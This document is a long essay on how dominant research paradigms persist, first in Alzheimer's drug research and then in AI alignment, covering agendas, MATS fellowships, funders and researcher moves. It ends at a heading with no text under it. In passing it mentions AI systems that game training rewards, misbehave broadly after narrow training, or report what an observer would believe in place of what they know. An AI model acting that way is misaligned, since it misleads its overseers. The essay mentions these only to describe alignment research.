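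Supporters blame the small budget. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California told Begley that funders had to choose the most promising studies and that more openness would not have brought faster progress. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, another leading amyloid researcher, also thought the budget had been too small, but had "no doubt" that broader research would have put the field further ahead.

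### The retracted *Nature* paper

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that a particular soluble cluster of amyloid impaired memory in rats. Piller writes in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer’s Cure* that a whistleblower contacted him in December 2021 about apparent misconduct in the field. In 2022 he presented evidence in *Science* that someone had manipulated images in the 2006 paper, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024.

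Other researchers had cited the paper more than 2,000 times, and it encouraged interest in soluble clusters. But the amyloid hypothesis did not depend on it. The main genetic discoveries came at least ten years earlier, and the antibodies that regulators later approved were not designed against the cluster the paper described. Several laboratories, including Selkoe's, had failed to find that cluster. Some people probably wasted years of work because of the paper, but it can't explain why the hypothesis had dominated the field since the early 1990s.

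### What the antibody trials found

Antibody drugs that clear amyloid from the brain provided the most direct test. Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments* recounts that Biogen stopped two large trials of one such drug, aducanumab, in March 2019 because it did not seem to help patients. Months later the company said a new analysis showed a benefit at the highest dose in one trial. American regulators approved the drug in 2021, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, did better.

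The table shows changes over about 18 months on a dementia scale that runs from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse.

| Drug and trial | Participants | Decline on placebo | Difference with drug | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, high dose (EMERGE) | 1,638 | 1.74 | −0.39 | 22% |
| Aducanumab, high dose (ENGAGE) | 1,647 | 1.56 | +0.03 | none |
| Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | 1,795 | 1.66 | −0.45 | 27% |
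| Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) | 1,736 | 2.42 | −0.70 | 29% |

If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab or donanemab ended their trials about where patients on placebo had been five months earlier. Brain scans showed swelling in about 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent of those on donanemab, compared with about 2 per cent on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms from it.

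These results partly vindicate the amyloid camp. If plaques were only a by-product, removing them should not have slowed the disease. Genetic evidence also supports the camp. Researchers in Iceland reported in 2012 that a mutation that lowers amyloid production protects its carriers from Alzheimer's. But more than 70 per cent of the decline continued after the drugs had cleared most of the plaque. Supporters reply that treatment started too late, after the damage had begun. Treating people who have plaques but no symptoms would test that.

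### The evidence in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether the benefit is worth having. A 2026 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It found that antibodies against amyloid had "trivial" effects on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*. The main trials of lecanemab and donanemab had only about 3,500 participants between them, so most of the data must have come from other trials. Some earlier antibodies removed little plaque, and including them would lower the average effect.

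The disagreement is also about what counts as a benefit. *抗阿茲海默症藥物療效定義引論戰 醫療界籲以病患為中心* (康, 2026) reports that the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argues the field has never agreed how large an effect must be to matter to patients, so words like "modest" have no clear meaning. One common proposal is that a patient must change by at least one point on the scale before a doctor would notice. Lecanemab would have had to prevent 60 per cent of the decline to save a full point in 18 months.

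This year's World Alzheimer Report concludes that Alzheimer's is no longer untreatable (Cassella, 2026, *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*). Evidence on longer treatment is mixed. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that lecanemab's benefit may last five years, while *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust* (Simons, 2026) describes a study that casts doubt on whether removing amyloid changes the long-term course of the disease. Long-term results are hard to interpret in either direction once the placebo group has ended.

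Rival approaches now get proper trials. Smith (2026), in *World Alzheimer Report 2026*, counts 158 drugs in 192 trials. One reason may be that the NIH's Alzheimer's budget grew from $425 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2019, so it could fund other ideas without taking money from amyloid researchers or waiting for them to retire.

So far, the ideas that Begley's sources defended have not done well in trials. In 2025 an antiviral drug failed to slow decline in a trial at Columbia University, and Tesi's anti-inflammatory drug missed its main goal in a mid-stage trial. These results weaken the claim that amyloid supporters kept an effective treatment from patients for 10 or 15 years. They don't prove the ideas wrong, because each comes from a single trial and amyloid researchers had many failures before lecanemab.

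### Why the two fields changed at different speeds

ImageNet provided a cheap test with a decisive result, while an Alzheimer's trial takes years, costs far more and may end in a dispute over a half-point difference. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a worse paradigm survives more easily where tests are weak. High costs also give more power to those who control the money, because an idea they won't fund may never get a trial. A simpler explanation is that neural networks were much better than the methods they replaced, and perhaps no rival to the amyloid hypothesis is much better than it. Slow change in Alzheimer's research is therefore not good evidence of entrenchment by itself.

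In both fields, many of the people who left were challengers. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had moved on before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. Neve left Alzheimer's research, and Tansey turned mainly to Parkinson's. Studies of what happens after eminent scientists die can't detect these departures, but losing challengers early may prolong a paradigm's dominance more than its leaders' long careers do.

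The history of neural networks shows that a dominant approach can fall while its defenders are still active. It can't show how often this happens, because people tell this story only because the rejected approach won. No one can know whether neural networks would have returned sooner if Minsky and Papert had left the field in 1970. Werbos's neglected thesis suggests that they might have, but the cost of computing suggests that the difference would have been small.

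Alzheimer's research may soon get a clearer test. *Investigational Alzheimer's drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests* (Bone, 2026) reports that a drug in the CELIA trial cut the decline in some cognitive functions by more than half over two years. The drug lowers production of tau, the protein in the tangles that Alzheimer saw alongside the plaques. Its developer is Biogen, which had invested heavily in aducanumab. The trial was mid-stage, and many Alzheimer's drugs have looked good at that point and failed later. If a large trial confirms the result, amyloid researchers will find it much harder to dispute the gap between this drug's results and those of amyloid drugs.

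## Do early alignment agendas and leading figures draw newcomers toward them?

Many newcomers to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, start on projects chosen by established researchers and funded by a few donors and companies, so early agendas have many ways to attract recruits. It is much harder to tell whether recruits come because of the agendas' founders. No one has studied this question in alignment the way Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences. The evidence consists of programme statistics, a co-authorship study, some accounts of the community's culture, and the opinions of researchers, most of whom have their own research agendas.

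### Three early agendas

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised systems that reason and act. One problem is working out what properties would let an AI that can rewrite its own code keep its goals through every rewrite. Researchers hope the answers would hold for any very capable AI, however engineers build it. The best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent alignment researchers credit his writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025).

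Prosaic alignment assumes that companies will build advanced AI with methods like today's machine learning, so researchers can begin with existing systems. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), coined the term. He also helped pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks fine. The problem is to train the AI to report what it knows rather than what a person looking at the picture would believe.

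Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code. Chris Olah coined the term, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. Some of them, including Olah, then moved to the AI company Anthropic. One of their best-known findings is that a language model can continue the sequence ABABA with B because certain components find an earlier A and copy whatever came after it.

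### How many people work on each agenda?

The best available headcounts come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. The table combines its estimates with those on the Shallow Review website.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve a model's behaviour through further training | More than 500 |
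| Reverse engineering | Work out which components of a network compute what | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's activity into concepts people can recognise | 50–100 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of what a network does | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds form shared concepts | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study how goals survive self-modification | 1–10 |
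| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

Iterative alignment and the two interpretability agendas are far larger than the theoretical ones. The website gives no figure for agent foundations as a whole, but lists ten pieces of work from the year. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and because one person can work on several agendas. A commenter also found that the entry for their own organisation listed papers that don't exist, so other entries may contain errors.

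Even so, the agendas' sizes fit poorly with a simple story about founders attracting followers. Arb Research calls the largest agenda "leaderless". It rests on the prosaic assumption, but companies would train their models to behave better even if Christiano had written nothing. Heuristic explanations, the agenda of the centre he founded, has at most ten people. Interpretability is the only one of the three early agendas whose founding programme, taking networks apart piece by piece, has itself grown large.

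### Learning from a mentor

The best-documented route into the field is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS says its summer 2026 programme, the largest until then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A cohort of that size is larger than the number of researchers in the table's last four rows combined. MATS began running three programmes a year in 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. It says that 75 per cent of its earlier alumni now work in the field.

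Each group of fellows forms around a mentor's research agenda, but how much freedom the fellows have varies. In a group building cybersecurity tests, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, settles on a topic with each fellow by the second week. In the largest group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, though fellows can pitch their own. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has mentored about 60 fellows, which is more people than most agendas in the table have.

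Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS staff choose advisers, advisers rate would-be mentors, and mentors choose fellows. This could work like Akerlof and Michaillat's model of tenure, in which established scientists favour candidates from their own school. For the winter of 2024–25, MATS had 12 advisers, most of whom worked in several areas. Six worked on control (keeping an AI from doing damage even if it tries to) or on attacking systems to find their weaknesses, five on mechanistic interpretability, and one on agent foundations. The table shows what happened to the mentor applicants.

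| Track | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Places for fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency, including agent foundations | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate despite being well represented among advisers, and agency did better with much less representation. This suggests that advisers did not simply favour their own area. Oversight and control had the most advisers and the highest acceptance rate, so favouritism remains possible there. MATS policy may also have mattered. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, after an earlier programme, MATS had decided to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". MATS also used lower-rated applicants to add variety.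 It could do this because one central staff oversees the whole process, a role no one has in a field where hundreds of departments hire separately.

Most newcomers lean towards empirical work before they meet a mentor. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 76 per cent of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 chose the empirical track and 31 per cent chose theory (they could choose more than one). About 6 per cent of those who chose the empirical track received an offer, as did 5 per cent of those who chose theory, so selection changed the balance very little.

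MATS's scoring for the empirical track favoured applicants whose experience was close to the mentors' projects. Research skills made up half of the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant who would otherwise score 8 out of 10 on everything would keep the 8 with directly relevant experience but drop to 6.4 with distant experience. The lower weight may be justified if relevant experience predicts good work, but it makes it harder for outsiders to get in, much like the pivot penalty that Hill, Yin and colleagues found in citations.

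Most fellows joined a group they had asked for. Of the 108 who accepted places, 37 per cent joined their first-choice group and 61 per cent joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. A further 22 per cent joined their fourth choice or lower, and the rest joined a group they had not ranked. Some of these fellows may have taken up an agenda they had not planned to work on.

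MATS could test whether mentors change what people go on to study. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. If those admitted were much more likely to be working on the mentor's agenda two years later than similar people who had just missed out, the mentor or the programme probably made the difference. MATS reports that in a survey of alumni about how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. This is only weak evidence of mentors' influence, because the respondents chose to take part and their answers don't show whether they would otherwise have worked on something else.

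### Money, forums and acquaintances

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the most prominent donor. Transformer reports that it gave more than $205 million to organisations and individuals "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, though that category is broader than alignment. The Shallow Review does not compile funding figures, and nobody can calculate Coefficient's share without a total for the field.

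A field can rely on one donor without relying on one idea. The *Shallow Review* lists Coefficient among the funders of at least 15 agendas, from sparse coding to the three-person learning-theoretic agenda. A donor that funds such varied work may do less to entrench an approach than ten donors who all favour the same one. But its mistakes may go uncorrected, because a researcher it turns down has few other places to apply. Coefficient also funds Transformer, paid for the *Shallow Review*, and was among the donors to MATS in 2024 under its old name. Much of the published information about the field therefore comes from organisations with the same backer, although Transformer's article is critical of the arrangement.

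Companies may have a stronger influence than donors, because they employ most of the people working on iterative alignment and control access to the newest models. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's process for approving publications affects which projects researchers are willing to start. This draws people towards work that suits their employer, which may differ from what a leading researcher would recommend.

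Reputation in alignment also depends on online forums. Anyone can post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, but its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. According to Transformer, would-be members have to win "significant trust" from existing ones, usually by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, and having a job in alignment is not enough. This gatekeeping probably favours people who share the members' idea of good work, but nobody has measured whether it favours particular agendas.

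Personal connections matter in hiring too. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Other employers, in alignment and elsewhere, presumably feel the same. Hiring acquaintances would help entrench an agenda if researchers mostly knew others who shared it, but the alignment community is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so they may well know people working on several agendas.

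### How interpretability drew in an older community

Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest example of an agenda drawing people in, because some of those people already had a field of their own. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had been examining the insides of language models since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop on it since 2018. Olah's group started with image recognition and turned to language in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the movement around the group then did not engage with the existing researchers, and often reinvented their methods and repeated their debates.

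Students and money nevertheless gave the older community reasons to adopt the newer label. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly attributed the surge of interest, which he called misguided, to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

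Newcomers may also learn a shortened history. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often start their language model reading lists in 2021 or 2022 and so leave out most earlier NLP work. A student who starts there will cite Olah's colleagues and may never find the older papers. The muscle disease papers that Greenberg studied were neglected in a similar way.

The label may not have changed what the NLP researchers did. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the two groups' methods were already similar, and that people often use "mechanistic" to describe who wrote a paper rather than how they did the work. A researcher could rename a project to attract students without changing direction. It is also uncertain how far the label has spread, since *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not broadly adopted it.

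Hendrycks may be right about the influence of Anthropic and its allies, but the approach also had its own merits. Olah introduced the term to set his work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's answer. Researchers were finding serious faults in those maps at the time, so many people would have wanted a better method whoever proposed it.

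### Who works with whom?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) has the largest dataset on who collaborates in the field. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword into AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within one camp. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of researchers from opposite camps, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

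By the same keywords, however, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had some work on both sides, so the camps are less separate than they appear from the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the camps, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between one camp and the other. But the figure is still 53 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of the same shape.

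When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their data, the share of collaborations that stayed within one camp rose to 91 per cent. Prominent researchers were apparently linking the camps more than dividing them, although people who write many papers also have more chances to work with both. The study can't show whether leaders attract newcomers to particular agendas within alignment, because it treats safety as a single category and leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on agent foundations appears.

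Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in the AI safety community. They examined the community's online forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. To illustrate how people enter the community, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. At each stage she learns from the community itself what it considers important.

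This plausibly explains how someone comes to share the field's basic assumptions. It explains less about why they might then choose interpretability over agent foundations, since the same forums discuss both. Ahmed and colleagues also say they did not examine parallel communities in depth, so the study does not show that alignment shapes its recruits more than other fields do, such as physics, where students also learn from physicists which problems matter.

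### Refine and the shortage of new agendas

Adam Shimi tried to counter the pull of existing agendas. In 2022, while working at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, he argued that conceptual alignment (work on what the problem is and what might solve it) was hard to enter and that the available mentorship was concentrated in a few existing directions. That August he began Refine, a three-month programme that paid five people to develop their own ideas. Shimi mentored them as a generalist, so that none of them worked for a researcher with an agenda to advance.

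Refine's goal was to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". By Shimi's count in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the five participants reached that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

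Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. If each had a 20 per cent chance of success, all five would fail about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Shimi's count also came only a few weeks after the programme ended, and a new agenda can easily take years to develop.

If anything, the result counts against the idea that mentors with agendas are the main obstacle, because Refine had no such mentors and still produced nothing radically new. Conjecture's post suggests that the narrowing happened earlier, during recruitment. Shimi had advertised on websites and chat groups used by rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). This drew similar people, and he wrote that there was no way he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. The sessions also consisted mostly of discussing two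 of his own concepts and giving feedback, so the participants may have avoided other people's agendas but spent three months with Shimi's framework instead.

Shimi later doubted the programme's goal of training people to find new directions. He wrote that this leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He ended the programme and went back to working on that question.

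### Do newcomers follow leaders or tractable problems?

John Wentworth, whose own agenda is natural abstractions, agrees that the field has clustered, but he doesn't think deference to leading figures is the main reason. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AIs argue opposing sides to help a person judge them. He gets modest results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

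This process can produce a lopsided field even if newcomers start out evenly divided and ignore what famous people think. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 an easier one (the numbers are invented). Each year, half of those still working on the hard problem give up, compared with a tenth of those on the easier one. After three years, about six people are left on the hard problem and 36 on the easier one, or 85 per cent of those remaining. An observer who saw only the result might think the newcomers had followed a leader.

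Wentworth adds two causes. Newcomers tend to turn away from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to approach it, and effective altruist student clubs, which he regards as the main source of recruits, attract people who lack the technical skill to find an approach. He thinks progress requires roughly the ability of someone with a physics PhD.

Other researchers disputed much of this. One later reviewer argued that a good deal of what Wentworth dismisses is sensible prioritisation, since working on a problem nobody can make progress on is a poor use of time. The reviewer also said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer praised the account of recruitment but thought that researchers can also do excellent work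 by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, but he acknowledges that his selection model doesn't depend on this, because the easier problem may also be the right one.

Most MATS applicants preferred empirical work before they had a chance to fail at theory, which suggests that selection after entry can't be the whole explanation. They may have expected empirical work to lead to results and jobs, or they may have been better at programming than at proofs. Either reason could explain their preference without the influence of a leading figure.

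Wentworth does give leaders a role in one part of his argument. He imagines the head of an AI company, "Sam", meeting two safety thinkers, "Eliezer" and "Paul". Eliezer thinks alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI. Paul's view, read loosely, allows it, so Sam adopts a version of that view as company policy. Wentworth offers no evidence that this happened. If something like it did happen, a leading figure's agenda would have spread because it suited a powerful organisation, and the people who took it up might have been responding more to the organisation than to the person.

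### Do able newcomers strike out on their own?

Nate Soares of MIRI says that, in his experience, every newcomer with real vision and drive pushes in a new direction rather than joining an existing one. He gives Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth, Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, as examples, and says that none of them speeds up the others' work. He has tried several times to get more than one such person to lead research in the same direction, and failed. Soares considers this healthy, because the range of possible approaches is so wide, but also worrying, because adding talented people may barely shorten the time to a solution.

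Suppose each approach would succeed after 20 to 40 years, with every length equally likely. On average, a single approach would take 30 years, the quickest of five independent approaches about 23, and the quickest of ten about 22. Ten people pursuing separate approaches would therefore succeed less than two years sooner than five. If ten people working together could finish one approach in half the time, a field that followed a leader might do better, provided the leader had chosen well.

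Soares's observation is partly true by definition. He is describing people with the vision to push in a promising direction, so he might not count a gifted newcomer who joined someone else's project and made it succeed. His observation is also weak evidence about everyone else. Soares expects later generations to follow whichever pioneers find something sufficiently interesting. One commenter replied that a field's first visionaries often draw in young talent, and that serious criticism of their ideas can take 20 or 30 years to develop. Soares and Shimi can therefore both be right, if the few people who start agendas go in different directions and most of the rest join existing ones.

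Most of the founders whom Soares and Shimi admire have attracted hardly any followers. The Shallow Review estimates that Kosoy's agenda has three full-time researchers, Wentworth's has one to ten, and the brain-inspired agenda of Steve Byrnes, whom Shimi also admires, has one to five. All three are well known in the field, so reputation alone evidently doesn't draw many recruits. Interpretability had a respected founder in Olah, but it also had companies to hire people, many mentors, and experiments that a newcomer could finish in a few months. Those advantages probably explain more of its growth than Olah's standing does, though he and his colleagues helped create some of them.

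### How alignment differs from the life sciences

Azoulay and colleagues studied the deaths of star biologists in fields with long-established departments and journals, whereas mechanistic interpretability only got its name in 2020. Most of the people who founded alignment agendas are still working, so it's too early to tell whether Planck's claim about generational change holds in this field.

Alignment researchers seldom have tenure, so few can hold a post for 30 years while defending the same idea. This removes one source of entrenchment, but it also makes unusual work risky, as it may have been for junior geologists when plate tectonics was new. A new alignment researcher might have a 12-week fellowship followed, with luck, by 6 to 12 months of further funding, and will need something to show at the end of each. This favours the quick, visible results that Wentworth complains about.

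Leading alignment researchers also have more direct control over who enters the field than the star biologists did, since hardly any of those biologists sat on grant panels. Several of the researchers who have advised MATS on its choice of mentors, including Nanda, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris, also supervise fellows. According to Filan, MATS requires advisers to declare conflicts of interest and ignores their ratings of themselves. But in a field this small, advisers will often know the people they rate.

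Akerlof and Michaillat's model suggests that this matters most where tests of quality are weak, as they may well be in alignment. Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but zero out of ten would still be unlikely if more than 28 per cent of alignment papers cited such a check. Without independent checks, evaluators can rely more on whom they trust.

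The subject changes quickly, which works against entrenchment. Yeast cells form spores the same way for decades, so a biologist who has mastered the process keeps that advantage, but the AI systems that alignment researchers study can be out of date within a year. Some interpretability researchers have already changed course. New topics also appear faster than anyone can come to dominate them. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, was a new agenda in the 2025 edition of the *Shallow review* and already had 17 pieces of work. A newcomer who chose it that year had no long-established authority to defer to.

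## What followed when leading alignment researchers left or changed course?

Most of the leading alignment researchers who left a job or changed subject did so in mid-career and are still working, so their moves only loosely resemble the 452 deaths that Azoulay and colleagues studied. They can take projects and colleagues to a new job, or keep arguing about a subject they no longer work on. Nobody has counted papers before and after these moves, so the evidence is mainly statements by the people involved, some headcounts from 2025 and a long history by one participant.

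That participant is Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 and now works on agent foundations. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers gave up on understanding intelligence and ended up accelerating AI development. His account is useful because he names people and dates and criticises his own conduct. But he relies heavily on memory, did not show the text to most of the people in it before posting, and favours the approach that lost support. He has withdrawn one accusation, about Dario Amodei's willingness to hold back a paper, after readers supplied evidence against it.

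### From agent foundations to prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, who did the most to argue for prosaic alignment, came from the older programme. He was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and co-wrote several papers on agent foundations. Over the next few years he argued that people might build advanced AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that its abilities would grow gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected them to jump much faster. Researchers at MIRI, his institute, thought that aligning an AI built without such new knowledge was probably infeasible. They stayed active and unpersuaded throughout the change, as Minsky and Papert did when neural networks revived.

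Outsiders entered the field at the same time. Amodei was still new to alignment when he led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the empirical approach. John Schulman, a co-author, worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI could hire both men without MIRI's agreement, so neither had to wait for MIRI's founders to leave.

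If anyone's reputation put newcomers off in these years, it was probably not that of alignment's leading researchers but that of mainstream machine-learning researchers, who generally considered the subject eccentric. DeepMind's technical safety team had trouble recruiting, and Ngo recalls that it mostly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background.

There is better evidence that agent foundations' share of the field fell than that the work itself shrank. By Ngo's figures, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In 2017 it also gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. MIRI's grant had grown more than sevenfold, but it was less than a tenth of these 2017 grants combined. An Open Philanthropy staff member explained that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would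 attract few new people to the field.

Ngo thinks the donor deferred to the taste of people who did not yet take the risk seriously. Wei Dai, who has written about alignment on LessWrong since its early years, objects that this is too easy on MIRI. MIRI had planned to build a safe, self-improving AI itself, with a small team and possibly a single philosopher, and Dai argues that a bigger grant in 2016 would have paid for that. Ngo replies that the plan would have failed harmlessly, since its first step was to solve the theory. Dai has little evidence of what MIRI intended in 2016. He relies on a plan from about 2013 that he can't remember MIRI retracting, and on a former employee's recollection. Still, his objection matters because if funders had sound reasons to doubt MIRI, its loss of position does not show that money pushed out a better approach.

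### How prosaic alignment spread

The main technique in the new approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Christiano, Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike all worked on it, first with simple simulated tasks and later with language models.

Research on large language models spread partly because alignment researchers moved between labs. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, where the most senior researchers doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence. He argued that it could, and he knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of its last public one. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the training of a version with human feedback. Morgan and colleagues found a similar pattern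 in computer science departments, where new professors brought research topics with them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, changed his mind about the feedback method without leaving. He later said, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy," but his team tried it and it worked. OpenAI had a similarly persuasive result when its human raters compared two models of very different sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. The comparison probably favors the smaller model, because its training had fitted it to the raters' tastes, but a company selling a chatbot would want the method anyway.

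Ngo gives more weight to Christiano's standing. He writes that when Christiano's forecasts came true, other researchers treated this as evidence for the strategy of OpenAI, where Christiano worked, and that Christiano did not correct them by criticising the company in public. A respected person could plausibly lend authority to an organisation in this way, but Ngo offers no survey or statements showing that researchers reasoned like this. Christiano also told Ngo that he had opposed scaling up one of OpenAI's early language models.

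Some of Ngo's critics offer simpler explanations. One commenter suggested that improving AI was much easier than aligning it, so any community working near the technology would have ended up doing more to improve AI than to align it. Another, whose early work supplied the main result of a well-known agent foundations paper, called the subject an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems companies are building. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) argues that new concepts rarely displace old ones before experiments support them. On this view, the alignment community's ideas, such as AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended, could not persuade machine-learning researchers in 2015 because there was nothing to test them on. The ideas gained acceptance after 2024, when researchers could watch models game their training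 rewards.

The last explanation fits the order of events well, though it explains the acceptance of alignment ideas better than the choice between the two agendas. Prosaic alignment researchers had language models to experiment on every year, while agent foundations researchers had no equivalent.

### MIRI leaves the field it founded

MIRI itself then gave up technical alignment research as its main activity. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the organization's new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

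The newsletter also said that MIRI would continue to support various technical research programmes. Within a few months, *MIRI updates* reported that the Agent Foundations team, which included the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. In August he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding. The decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year.

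The old line of work clearly shrank at MIRI. A member of its communications team wrote, in a forum discussion that Roko started, that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a technical governance team. The effect on the wider field is harder to see. Most of the people who took up the work had already been doing it. Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026) described the former team as still producing a lot of great thinking. Demski has since supervised newcomers through the MATS fellowship. Few people worked on agent foundations in 2025, but there is no count for 2023 to compare with.

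At least one established researcher, Ngo, came to agent foundations from elsewhere. He had been fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field, and says he took it up about two years before writing his history, which would be around the time MIRI let the team go. This looks a little like the outsiders who entered a biologist's subfield after the biologist's death, though Ngo attributes his move to disappointment with the alternatives rather than to any room left by MIRI's departure.

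MIRI's case also reverses Planck's story, because the founders abandoned the programme and their younger colleagues kept it going. Agent foundations survived, at least on a small scale, after Yudkowsky concluded that it would not succeed in time, though it had less money and no institute to support it. This suggests that it had not lasted only because of his authority.

### Christiano's two changes of direction

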